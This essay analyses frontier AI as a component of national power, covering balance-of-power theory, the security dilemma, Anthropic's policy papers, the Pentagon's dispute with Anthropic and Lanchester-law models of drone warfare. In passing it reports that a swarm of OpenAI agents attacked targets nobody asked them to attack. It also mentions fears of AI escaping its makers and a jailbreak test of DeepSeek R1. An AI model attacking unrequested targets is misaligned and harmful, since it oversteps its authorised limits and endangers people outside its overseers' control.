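# Capability Gaps and the Balance of Power in Frontier AI for Defence and Science

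## Capability gaps, parity and the balance of power: the basic ideas

Governments now treat artificial intelligence as a component of national power, much as earlier governments treated steel, oil or nuclear physics. Many officials and company executives argue that a country's armed forces and research institutions must have the most advanced AI models, because a rival with better ones would gain power over that country. This argument rests on ideas, older than computing, about what counts as power, when one state's lead endangers another, and how much power a state needs to be safe.

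### Frontier models and their makers

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable at the time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, summarise intelligence reports and plan a chemistry experiment, whereas an older military system might only have picked out ships in satellite photographs. A model stops being a frontier model as better ones appear. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, calls frontier AI a moving target. People once thought that a computer able to win at chess would be intelligent, but after one won, they considered it just programming. A government that aims to "have frontier AI" therefore has a goal with no end point, unless it also specifies the task.

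Few organisations can build such models, and most of them are companies in two countries. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, describes the field as bipolar, with the United States and China dominant, and names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the largest sources of innovation. Companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, also build China's leading models. In nuclear physics, space flight and the internet, by contrast, public money drove the discoveries. The US government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, by Segal's figures, while American private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024. The government therefore has to buy AI from companies, or persuade or compel them to cooperate. Segal thinks Beijing has a steadier relationship with its firms, because the Communist Party sets the long-term strategy and steers private effort towards it.

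### Five gaps that people confuse

A capability gap is a difference between what two states can do. There are at least five such gaps in AI, though the phrase "the AI gap" suggests only one, and the same state need not lead in all of them.

The gap in the best model is the difference between the strongest models that each side's developers have built. The gap in compute is the difference in computing power for training and running models. A state with more compute can train larger models and run more copies of the models it has. But more compute does not guarantee better models, partly because developers can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This is called distillation, and it transfers part of the stronger model's ability.

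The gap in access concerns which models a state's own agencies and laboratories may use. A government may not be able to use a model built in its own country. Segal recounts how Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in late 2025 and early 2026 over AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons; the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk while American forces were still using its Claude model in operations in Iran. A state with no frontier developer may have good access by buying it, but a supplier can cut it off.

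Adoption means putting an available model to regular use in a force, agency or laboratory. This involves connecting it to data, training staff, rewriting procedures and learning when not to trust it. Segal reports that middle powers such as India, Japan and South Korea hope adoption will matter at least as much as invention. But using a model more does not always mean using it well. Horowitz describes periods of hype, when users overestimate a technology and stop looking for its errors, and later periods when they trust it too little. Either mistake can cause a force to fall behind in adoption.

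The gap in fielded forces is the difference between the units, weapons and trained people that each side could send into a fight now.

Suppose companies in one country have built the world's best model, and a rival country's best is a year behind. The leader's officials spend two years approving the model for secret networks, and its navy owns few drones for the model to direct. Meanwhile, the rival has put its weaker model into thousands of drones and rehearsed with them. The first country leads in models but trails in fielded forces, and test scores would show only the lead. Net assessment compares how the two sides would perform against each other, taking organisation and strategy into account.

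Tanks are a similar case. German armour led the attack through the Ardennes in 1940, but the strategist Bernard Brodie, whom Jervis (1978) quotes in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, judged that a properly concentrated French armoured reserve could have turned the attack into a disaster for Germany. If he was right, France's problem was how it deployed its armour.

### Three meanings of "balance of power"

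Writers use "balance of power" for a distribution, a tendency and a policy, often without saying which. As a distribution, it means how much power each state has, even if the shares are very unequal. As a tendency, it means that states, left to themselves, repeatedly counterbalance whichever state grows strongest. As a policy, it means a government's effort to stop any one state from dominating the rest.

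Hans Morgenthau, whose *Politics Among Nations* (1948) shaped the postwar study of the subject, said he used the term "balance of power" in four ways: for a policy, for an actual state of affairs, for a roughly equal distribution of power, and for any distribution of power. He thought the struggle for power among several states necessarily led to both a balance and policies for preserving it.

Kenneth Waltz, in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), relied almost entirely on the tendency for balances of power to form. According to John Mearsheimer's *Reckless States and Realism*, Waltz assumed that states act in anarchy, meaning that no higher authority sits above them, and that their primary motive is to survive. From these assumptions Waltz deduced that states care greatly about their position relative to others. They respond to a stronger power by building up their own strength (internal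 balancing) or by finding allies (external balancing). A balance can form even if no statesman wants one. As Christensen and Snyder observe in *Chain gangs and passed bucks*, this theory is about properties of the whole system, such as the recurrence of war, and does not fit easily with the work of scholars who apply it to more practical questions. It cannot by itself predict how Japan, for example, will respond to a Chinese lead in AI.

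Stephen Walt amended balance-of-power theory in *The Origins of Alliances*, which studied alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979 and concluded that states form them to balance threats and not simply power. In his account, threat depends on strength, nearness, offensive capability and apparent intentions. An AI lead held by a hostile neighbour is therefore a much greater threat than the same lead held by a distant ally, even though both give the holder equal power. Not everyone accepts that balancing, whether against power or threats, is the normal response. The historian Paul Schroeder denied that it is the most common thing states do.

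Because of this ambiguity, a minister who wants better models "to preserve the balance of power" may mean either matching a rival or keeping their own country well ahead. According to Mearsheimer, even the states in Waltz's theory aim to be somewhat more powerful than their potential rivals.

### Parity, sufficiency and superiority

A state makes an absolute gain when it becomes better off than it was, and a relative gain when it becomes better off compared with another state. If AI raises one country's research output by 20 per cent and its rival's by 40 per cent, both have gained in absolute terms, but the first has lost relative to the second. Waltz held that states which must look after their own safety will ask who gains more, since a rival could use its larger share to arm itself.

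Parity exists when neither side's capability gives it a usable advantage over the other. It does not require equal numbers. At the London naval conference of 1930, Japan asked for 70 per cent of the American strength in heavy cruisers and objected to 60. Its spokesman said the lower ratio would leave the United States able to attack, and Jervis notes that American naval officers agreed it would endanger Japan's supremacy in its home waters. The argument was about what each fleet could do after crossing an ocean, and by that measure a smaller fleet near home could match a larger one far from home.

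Superiority means having the usable advantage that parity excludes. Its extreme form is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others and keep that position. Sufficiency means that a state has enough capability for its purpose, whatever its rivals have. A hospital laboratory that needs a model to read tissue samples has enough when the readings are accurate, even if a better model exists abroad. Sufficiency is harder to define for an air force, because the capability it needs depends on the opponent it must be able to beat.

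Sufficiency can still make sense in military affairs when a state has a margin of safety. Jervis argues that states that could survive a surprise attack need not match others' arms in peacetime, because they have time to see what the others do and then respond. His example is the American dispute over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme believed that the United States would not be in danger even if the Soviet Union gained a lead, while advocates thought catastrophe was all but certain if the Soviets got the weapon first. Both sides could have accepted the same estimate of Soviet progress and still disagreed about the programme, because they disagreed about what a lead would allow the leading state to do.

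### The security dilemma

Jervis's article is the standard account of the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and lead them to respond. A householder can put bars on the windows without endangering the neighbours, but states seldom have such options. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy strong enough for that could also raid coasts, stop trade and isolate colonies. Japan could therefore worry about British ships without believing that Britain meant harm.

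Fear can keep states from cooperating even when they want the same thing. Jervis illustrates this with Rousseau's stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag if they all work together, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Each hunter prefers the stag but may chase a rabbit because he doubts the others will stay. The more he stands to lose if they desert, the more tempted he is to desert first. Jervis thinks this fear of being exploited is what drives the security dilemma most.

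Two variables determine how severe the dilemma becomes. One is whether offence or defence has the advantage. Jervis splits this into two questions. Does it take more or less than a dollar of defence to offset a dollar of attacking forces? And with the forces it already has, does a state do better to strike first or to wait?

Whether an arms race settles down depends on how much it costs to offset each dollar a rival spends. In a hypothetical case where 50 cents offsets a dollar, one side spends an extra $1 billion, the other replies with $500 million, the first answers with $250 million, and so on, until their combined extra spending approaches $2 billion. In general, if offsetting a dollar costs *r* dollars and *r* is below 1, the total approaches 1/(1 − *r*) times the opening sum. If *r* is 1 or more, the replies never shrink, and the race stops only when one side can't or won't keep spending.

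Jervis's other variable is whether anyone can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. A line of forts can't be used to invade a neighbour, so a state that builds one becomes safer while doing little to threaten others, and its choice gives them some evidence of its intentions. Many weapons are harder to classify. Anti-aircraft missiles look defensive, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them. Jervis combines the two variables to describe four possible worlds.

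| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive and defensive postures look alike | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm and act like aggressors | A security dilemma, but states' security needs may be compatible |
| Offensive and defensive postures differ visibly | No security dilemma, but aggression remains possible; others get warning | Doubly stable |

States can misjudge which box they are in. Before 1914 most European leaders thought that attack had the advantage, so they armed quickly and felt pressure to move first. In the war, trenches and machine guns gave defence the advantage. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, questions the bottom right-hand box. When defence has the advantage, states of every kind buy defensive arms, so buying them reveals little about motives. Montgomery finds that states can safely show peaceful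 intentions only when offensive and defensive forces differ and neither has the advantage.

### Deterrence and strategic stability

Deterrence means preventing an action by making the actor expect to lose more than it gains. A state can do this by making an attack likely to fail (denial) or by threatening retaliation (punishment). Second-strike capability is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. A counterforce strike is an attempt to remove that ability by destroying an opponent's nuclear weapons before they can be launched.

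Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear power feels pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. Horowitz adds that war can still happen, but only if someone deliberately chooses it.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest military example of sufficiency. No one can reliably defend a city against them, but each side can protect enough missiles to retaliate, and Jervis treats this as equivalent to an advantage for the defence. Submarine missiles, for example, are not a means of finding and sinking the other side's submarines, so each government can decide how much retaliation is enough regardless of how many missiles the other has.

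Critics replied that numbers still matter because allies and enemies may see a larger arsenal as a sign of will, and because a state with more missiles might fight a slow nuclear war of attrition. Jervis answered that both objections depend on what leaders believe, and that American statements had done much to shape those beliefs. If the weaker side clearly does not believe it is weaker, the stronger side gains little by standing firm. This argument holds only while the second strike is secure.

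### Where a general-purpose model fits

Offensive and defensive uses of a general-purpose model are hard to tell apart. In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military uses of AI are deeply integrated and often functionally identical, so outsiders could check on them only by prying into military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies jointly enforce visible differences, such as distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks for military systems. Until someone does so, rivals can learn little from large purchases of compute. Jervis remarks that a new transport link alarms neighbours more when it has no commercial value, because only an army could want it. A data centre nearly always has commercial value, so the purchase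 need not alarm a rival, though it cannot reassure one either.

AI has many uses, so there is no single answer to whether it favours attack or defence. The same ability to find flaws in software helps defenders repair them and intruders exploit them. Which side benefits more will depend on how fast each can act, and the answer for computer networks may not hold for drones or submarines. Jervis's spending question therefore has to be asked separately for each use, and the calculation has to include the costs of adoption and equipment as well as the model.

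In Jervis's terms, this puts general-purpose models in the top row of the table, but the column is uncertain. That uncertainty can itself do harm. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, stresses that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology, whatever its real state. Leaders who wrongly think that a rival's next model will give the attacker a decisive edge may behave as the governments of 1914 did. Better evidence about adoption and fielded forces could correct some of those mistakes, because new units and exercises are usually easier to observe than the abilities of an unreleased model.

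## The argument that defence and science need the most advanced models

Officials and executives who want soldiers and scientists to have the best AI rarely give their whole argument at once. Assembled from their speeches and papers, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Frontier models add materially to military and scientific power.
2. What counts is power relative to rivals.
3. Rivals will acquire such models whatever one does.
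4. Falling behind is costly and hard to reverse.
5. A state must therefore adopt frontier models and stay ahead.

Whether models add to power is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between a cyber unit and an infantry battalion. The premise about relative power is Waltz's point about relative gains, and it applies better to navies than to laboratories. A navy is worse off when a hostile navy improves, but a vaccine designed by a rival's model still protects one's own patients. Scientific institutes need a further reason to care whether their models are better than a rival's, usually that research contributes to weapons and industry.

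The claim that rivals will build the most advanced models anyway can mean that a state's own restraint won't stop them or, more strongly, that nothing will, including export controls. People who make the claim switch between these two meanings.

*AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Donald Trump put the premise about falling behind bluntly in September 2026, when he said that "whoever wins AI wins". The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead. Both men assume that one side will win permanently. If the lead changes with each new model, falling behind is a temporary disadvantage.

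Even if all four premises are true, they show only that a state should not fall behind. Two rivals could both achieve that by staying level, but they can't both stay ahead, so the premises don't support the stronger conclusion that a state should stay ahead.

### Access, lead and denial

People draw three different policies from this argument, and each policy needs a premise of its own.

The modest policy is to give a state's forces and laboratories access to frontier models, whoever builds them. Japan or India could do this by buying access. The argument for this policy also assumes that a cheaper or older model would fail at the job, which is doubtful for much ordinary work. Kumari cites figures from *Fortune* in which Chinese models handle about 75 per cent of a set of engineering tasks at around a fifth of the cost of American ones, while American frontier models keep an advantage on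 the hardest tasks. A model well behind the frontier can be good enough for a ministry that wants its correspondence sorted, but it may not be for a cyber unit looking for a flaw that everyone else has missed.

Seeking a lead in AI makes sense only if being ahead brings an advantage that being level does not, and if the rival's response won't cancel it. In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026) argues that advocates of a lead mostly assume this. He asks which capability the lead is in, whether that capability works outside a benchmark and against the other side's countermeasures, and whether the lead will outlast the next release. A higher place on a general leaderboard might not matter at all, but a Chinese system that could attack American weapons networks would matter a great deal if no American system could detect the attack or recover from it.

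Denial means keeping frontier models, or the chips needed for them, away from a rival. Testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. The argument for denial adds the premise that denial works without unacceptable drawbacks. This contradicts the strong reading of the third premise, that a rival will get the models whatever anyone does. Supporters of export controls can therefore accept only the weak reading, that China will keep trying but others can affect how fast it succeeds.

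Trying to deny China advanced AI could disrupt US weapons supply, because China can restrict exports of the rare earths used in precision-guided missiles and drones. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* describes this as Washington's main difficulty in holding Beijing back. Restricting access to models can also shut out citizens of friendly states. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

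### From Aschenbrenner's essay to Anthropic's two futures

Much of the current argument goes back to *Situational Awareness*, an essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. He thought it plausible that by about 2027 AI systems would be able to do the work of AI researchers, and that automated research would then produce many years of progress in a short time. If so, he argued, a lead of a year or two could be as decisive in war as the American-led coalition's technical superiority over Iraq in 1991. He wanted far tighter security at the AI companies and expected the US government to eventually run the development of these systems. He also argued that a comfortable lead would make the work safer, because the leader could use part of it to get the systems under control.

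The fullest recent statement of this argument is Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026), which describes two scenarios for 2028. In the first, the US government has closed the gaps in its export controls and stopped Chinese labs from distilling American models. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and their lead is growing. In the second, the government has done neither, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

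Anthropic asserts each of the premises. It says that a government controlling a model with some new ability, such as finding software vulnerabilities or coordinating a swarm of drones, could field that ability in "weeks, not years". It expects frontier models to shorten research cycles in semiconductors, biotechnology and advanced materials, so that a lead in AI becomes a lead across military technology. It also argues that catching up is difficult because more compute allows more experiments, which yield better algorithms, and because models will increasingly help to build their successors.

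It parts from Aschenbrenner and Trump in rejecting the picture of a race with a finish line. Anthropic describes a continuing contest on four fronts:

- intelligence, meaning who develops the most capable models;
- domestic adoption, meaning who integrates AI best into business and government;
- global distribution, meaning whose AI the world economy runs on;
- resilience, meaning who stays politically stable through the economic change.

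The paper ranks intelligence first, but concedes that China could overcome a deficit in it by adopting near-frontier systems faster. In the paper's bad scenario, China gains military and economic power with slightly weaker models. That concession weakens the claim about weeks, because faster adoption would give little advantage if any government could field a new ability that quickly. As evidence of speed, the paper notes that the People's Liberation Army is already procuring commercial systems, including DeepSeek models, but procurement is an early step towards a working unit.

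Anthropic puts the current US lead at "at least several months" and the lead it hopes for at 12 to 24 months. It cites a study in which tighter controls would leave the United States with roughly 11 times the compute of China's AI sector, but it does not convert that ratio into months. A later article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, allows a rough check. It puts Chinese labs six to seven months behind, and 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American labs, which is just inside Anthropic's range. But no policy could stop all following, which includes reading published research and reusing proven methods as well as distillation. Reaching even 12 months would therefore probably require chip controls that slowed Chinese labs considerably more than they do now.

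Anthropic also claims that a close race weakens safety. If Chinese labs are level or close behind, it argues, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of losing ground. The mechanism is plausible, but Anthropic's evidence is about how careful Chinese labs are, not how competition affects safety. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for defeating safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American reference models.

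Those figures are a reason to care who leads, but they don't show that a narrow gap makes labs careless. Showing that would require evidence of how the same labs behave when the gap is wide and when it is narrow. American labs also race one another, so the pressure between Anthropic and OpenAI would remain even if both had a two-year lead over DeepSeek.

### Slowing down while staying ahead

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI models' capabilities to improve more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that no one had asked them to attack. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with employee-like access, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of improvement,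 and that governments seek some coordination with authoritarian states.

Bauschard, quoting Amodei's essay, reports his view that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed more than that, China would pull ahead, and Amodei thinks it could then "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. He therefore also asked for chip controls, action against smuggling and distillation, and better security at AI companies. Kumari reports that he expects these measures to widen the democracies' lead over the next three to five years.

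The September paper is consistent with the May paper if they are read as a two-stage plan. The May paper explains how to get a lead of a year or two, and the September paper explains how to use it. This is close to Aschenbrenner's idea of using a lead to work on safety.

The second stage has begun before the first is complete. Amodei writes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the danger. American experts put China about six months behind or less, according to the Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*, which summarises reporting by the *New York Times*. If Chinese progress is independent of American progress, a six-month lead would let the United States delay by at most six months before China caught up. The rest of the extra time has to come from a wider lead, an agreement, or Chinese labs slowing down because they have fewer American advances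 to follow.

The two texts also draw opposite lessons from the same acceleration. In May it made 2026 the "breakaway opportunity for American AI", but by September it had become the main reason to slow down. Amodei can hold both views if he wants China to slow down more than America, but China has no reason to cooperate. Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently second. Anthropic had argued in May that safety talks go best when the United States is far ahead. A large lead may persuade Beijing to negotiate, but it also gives Beijing a reason to refuse any terms that preserve that lead.

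Bauschard accuses Amodei of a deeper contradiction, fearing that AI will escape its makers but assuming that Chinese AI will obey Beijing. This criticism is only partly fair. In the sentence Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would risk losing control of their AI, and that they could dominate militarily even if they kept control. But Amodei leaves out the step from a better model to a drone force, which needs factories, minerals, engineers and trained units.

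Amodei maintains both parts of his position in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He proposes legal speed limits on AI that builds AI, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and repeats that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

### What the companies stand to gain

Anthropic sells the product that it says democracies must have. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it filed a draft for a stock-market listing in early June. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the company boasts of a potential market of $30 trillion and is currently winning the race whose pace it wants to set. The policies it recommends would also hurt its competitors. Chinese developers offer models of nearly comparable ability, often for a fraction of the price, and NDTV describes them as a threat to the market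 share of Anthropic and OpenAI. Curbs on chips and distillation would make it harder for those developers to compete, and a government campaign to export American AI would bring Anthropic customers.

China's state press has seized on this. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes *China Daily*, which accused the American companies of trying to hold back China's progress and keep investors enthusiastic. The newspaper speaks for the Chinese government, which has its own interest in weaker controls.

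A commercial motive doesn't make any of the premises false, but it is a reason for someone with nothing to sell to check how much of Chinese progress comes from distillation, how quickly a force can field a new model, and how much worse the second-best model would be. There is also some evidence that the motive isn't purely commercial, since Anthropic gave up military business in 2026 rather than drop two restrictions.

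### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Segal uses the dispute as an example of a gap in access. In it, both a government and a supplier treated something else as more important than the military having frontier AI.

According to Anthropic's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government, and by September it was insisting on "all lawful uses". Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic signed a $200 million contract between those dates. The Hindustan Times reports that the company cut some 25 pages of restrictions to two, which barred the use of Claude for domestic surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons.

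The blog Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) uses the appeals court's opinion to date the events of the dispute. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, directed his department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept it, and Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth determined that Claude was a significant supply chain risk. On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

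The department then found it hard to do without them. The Hindustan Times reports that in mid-July several large defence contractors received a letter telling them to remove Anthropic products from software in weapons and control systems by 1 September. About a month later they learned that they did not have to do so immediately, though the litigation could change that again. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps defend military networks, kept testing Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding software flaws. It used the model experimentally to probe American military networks and to look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. NSA officials said that without Mythos it would be much harder to find and fix vulnerabilities in American systems. A senior official who had recently left the government compared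 stopping its use altogether to "unilateral disarmament".

The comparison with unilateral disarmament is imperfect. A state disarms unilaterally when it gives up a weapon that its enemy keeps. If China was up to six months behind, it may not yet have had a model as good as Mythos, in which case the United States would have been giving up a lead. The Pentagon could also have reversed a ban within weeks, as it did with the contractors, whereas a scrapped missile force takes years to rebuild. And the NSA was still testing whether Mythos could break into well-protected foreign networks, so part of the capability the official described was still unproven.

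The comparison is stronger for defence. The flaws in American military networks exist whether or not the NSA looks for them, and each month without the best tool for finding them leaves more flaws for an intruder to use. The argument still depends partly on whether another American company could supply a model that does the job nearly as well. The case supports access to a frontier model for one demanding task, but has little bearing on the department's other uses of Claude.

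Hegseth had reasons for turning the model down. A commander needs to know that his software will do what he orders, and a supplier that can veto uses could do so in the middle of an operation. The appeals court accepted a version of this argument in September, when it found by two votes to one that the department had "ample support" for its decision. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse functions that the department thought its contract allowed. The majority did not doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that its actions decide the legal question. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought that the law does not apply to a contractor that openly enforces restrictions it has declared.

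A federal judge in California, Rita Lin, had ruled the other way in August on a parallel designation. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that both rulings can stand because they rest on different statutes. The statute in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, while the one in the Washington case covers "any person" who might manipulate it. Lin's injunction remains in force, but the Pentagon can use the Washington statute to exclude Claude from its own contracts. The Washington ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

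The majority's reading could apply well beyond one company, since other developers also train their models to refuse some requests. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that presumptively covers every contractor. A week later Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, and other former security officials backed the company, claiming its position strengthens America's global edge in AI, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. Both sides appeal to national strength, but that goal does not settle whether a supplier may set limits.

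The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Two days later, Samuel Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

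### Whether the race creates its own necessity

Critics object that acting on the third premise makes it true. Each side builds because it expects the other to build, then cites the other's progress as proof. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Irene Zhang (2026) translates a post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, who says that slowing his own work would be pointless because other companies would develop their models anyway. He writes that he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race" and that he especially does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. Amodei gives nearly the same reason for not stopping, with the roles reversed. Liu was writing about companies and his own career, so his post is weak evidence about Beijing's intentions, but it does show American leadership serving as a motive to catch up.

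The race could also cause the conflict it is meant to prevent. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warns that if Beijing believed American companies were close to human-level AI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American projects before the United States gained a lasting advantage.

Defenders of the premise can reasonably reply that American pressure did not create China's ambition. Anthropic points out that Beijing launched its Made in China 2025 plan and its national chip investment fund years before the American export controls. Defenders can add that even if mutual fear drives the race, it is dangerous for one side to quit alone, as Jervis's stag hunt illustrates. A government that stopped first would need a way to check that its rival had stopped too.

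The reply is weaker on pace, because a state can want frontier models for its own reasons and still depend on its rival for how quickly it gets them. In ChinaTalk's example, American labs hold back each new model for an extra six months. If following the Americans saves Chinese labs about six months, the delay would deprive them of about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Restricting American compute or automated research would shrink the lead, but ChinaTalk doubts it would eliminate it. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* likewise considers slowing at home worthwhile despite the threat from China, and favours moving to an international arrangement as early as possible.

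If those estimates are right, the United States has more room to slow down than Amodei's limit implies, and rivals determined to get there "whatever one does" would still take longer if it did. No one has tested this by slowing down. Chinese labs' dependence on American models may also not last, since a lab whose own models could do much of its research would have less need to follow American ones.

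## What frontier models add to military power

The US Department of War believes it must have the most capable AI models to stay ahead of competitors, according to *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington. That belief assumes that frontier models add materially to military power, but much of the evidence people offer for this concerns narrow systems, which do one task and can run on a chip inside a weapon. A drone that follows a tank in its last seconds of flight, for example, uses a narrow system. A frontier model is far too large to fit in the drone and runs in a data centre, where it might help plan the raid or look for a way into the enemy's network.

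### Narrow systems and general models

Neither the Russian Lancet nor the drones in the Pentagon's Replicator programme need a frontier model on board. The Lancet, a typical narrow system, is a munition that loiters in the air until it has a target. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that the Lancet tracks targets with a computing module made by Nvidia. The paper also describes Replicator, a plan to field thousands of autonomous drones, each far cheaper than a conventional aircraft.

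Systems like these have not yet given anyone a lasting lead. CNAS (2024) found that people still piloted most drones in Ukraine and that neither side had gained a decisive edge. Much of the technology was commercial, so each side could buy what the other had just tried. Drones have become more autonomous since then, but rivals can still copy commercial parts.

*The LLM Mirage* (2026) makes the strongest case for small models. It argues that advantage now goes to whoever can destroy expensive equipment with cheap weapons, and that a small model which improves a munition's chance of a kill can matter more strategically than a vastly more powerful general model "used for benign applications". This comparison is too easy, because a general model doing harmless work adds nothing to military power, however capable it is. A fairer comparison would be with a general model that helps to plan a campaign.

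*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper for OpenAI based partly on interviews with senior national security figures, takes the opposing view that general models may have the greatest potential to change warfare. It accepts that specialised models are already changing it, but argues that the boundary is blurring as general systems take over specialised functions. It also concedes that AI was not yet changing the foundations of national power, either because it was not capable enough or because nobody had found the right way to use so much output. This concession is more persuasive than the paper's forecast about general models, because OpenAI sells them.

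### RAND's four competitions

The most systematic attempt to work out what AI would change is *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026), which seven researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, published in January. They divided warfare into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. They reasoned from mathematical models and military history about what would happen if human brainpower stopped being a bottleneck, so their results are conditional forecasts, not measurements of what current models can do.

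#### Quantity against quality

In the first contest, RAND's team concluded that AI favours quantity over quality. For decades the Pentagon has bought small numbers of very good, very expensive aircraft. An autonomous aircraft needs no ejection seat, life support or pilot training, and a force can store it for years like a missile. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable*, an account of the study, reports the team's estimate that a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would cost 4.7 times less than a crewed Chinese J-20.

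To judge how many cheap aircraft can beat a few good ones, the team used Lanchester's square law. *The planar Lanchester model of insurgent warfare* (2025) traces it to Frederick Lanchester's work on air warfare in 1916. Suppose one side has *A* aircraft, each of which destroys *a* enemies an hour, and the other has *B* aircraft, each of which destroys *b*. Each side then loses aircraft at a rate set by how many enemies are shooting at it:

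d*B*/d*t* = −*aA* and d*A*/d*t* = −*bB*

Multiplying the first equation by *bB* and the second by *aA* makes both right-hand sides equal to −*abAB*. The left-hand sides, *aA* × d*A*/d*t* and *bB* × d*B*/d*t*, are therefore equal, so *aA*² − *bB*² stays the same throughout the fight. If this difference is positive at the start, side *B* runs out of aircraft first. A side's fighting strength is therefore the quality of its units multiplied by the square of their number. The number is squared because a larger force has more shooters and also gives the enemy more targets to deal with.

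In RAND's example, 300 excellent autonomous jets meet 950 cheaper drones, and each jet is nine times as lethal as a drone.

- Jets: 9 × 300² = 810,000
- Drones: 1 × 950² = 902,500

The law implies that the drones would win with about 304 left, since 304² is roughly the difference between the two totals. They would lose about 646 aircraft in destroying 300 jets. Under Lanchester's equations, the jets would start by killing about 2.8 drones for each loss. ScienceBlog puts the ratio at nine to one, but that would hold only against an equal number of drones.

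The drones win only narrowly. The two sides would be equal at 900 drones, and the jets would win if each were worth slightly more than ten drones. The researchers took the nine-to-one figure from the German Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, which was roughly that much more lethal than the American P-51D Mustang. They think this is about the largest advantage any side could achieve against a sophisticated opponent.

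A side needs three times as many aircraft, the square root of nine, to offset a ninefold advantage in quality. It therefore spends less overall if each of its aircraft costs less than a third as much as an enemy aircraft. If each of the 300 jets cost as much as a J-20, and 4.7 times as much as a drone, the 950 drones would together cost about two-thirds as much as the jets.

Under Lanchester's square law, a model that doubled the quality of every drone would add as much strength as 41 per cent more drones, so a rival with a worse model but spare factories could keep up by building them. But copying software onto a thousand drones costs almost nothing, so a better model could still be the cheapest way to gain that much strength.

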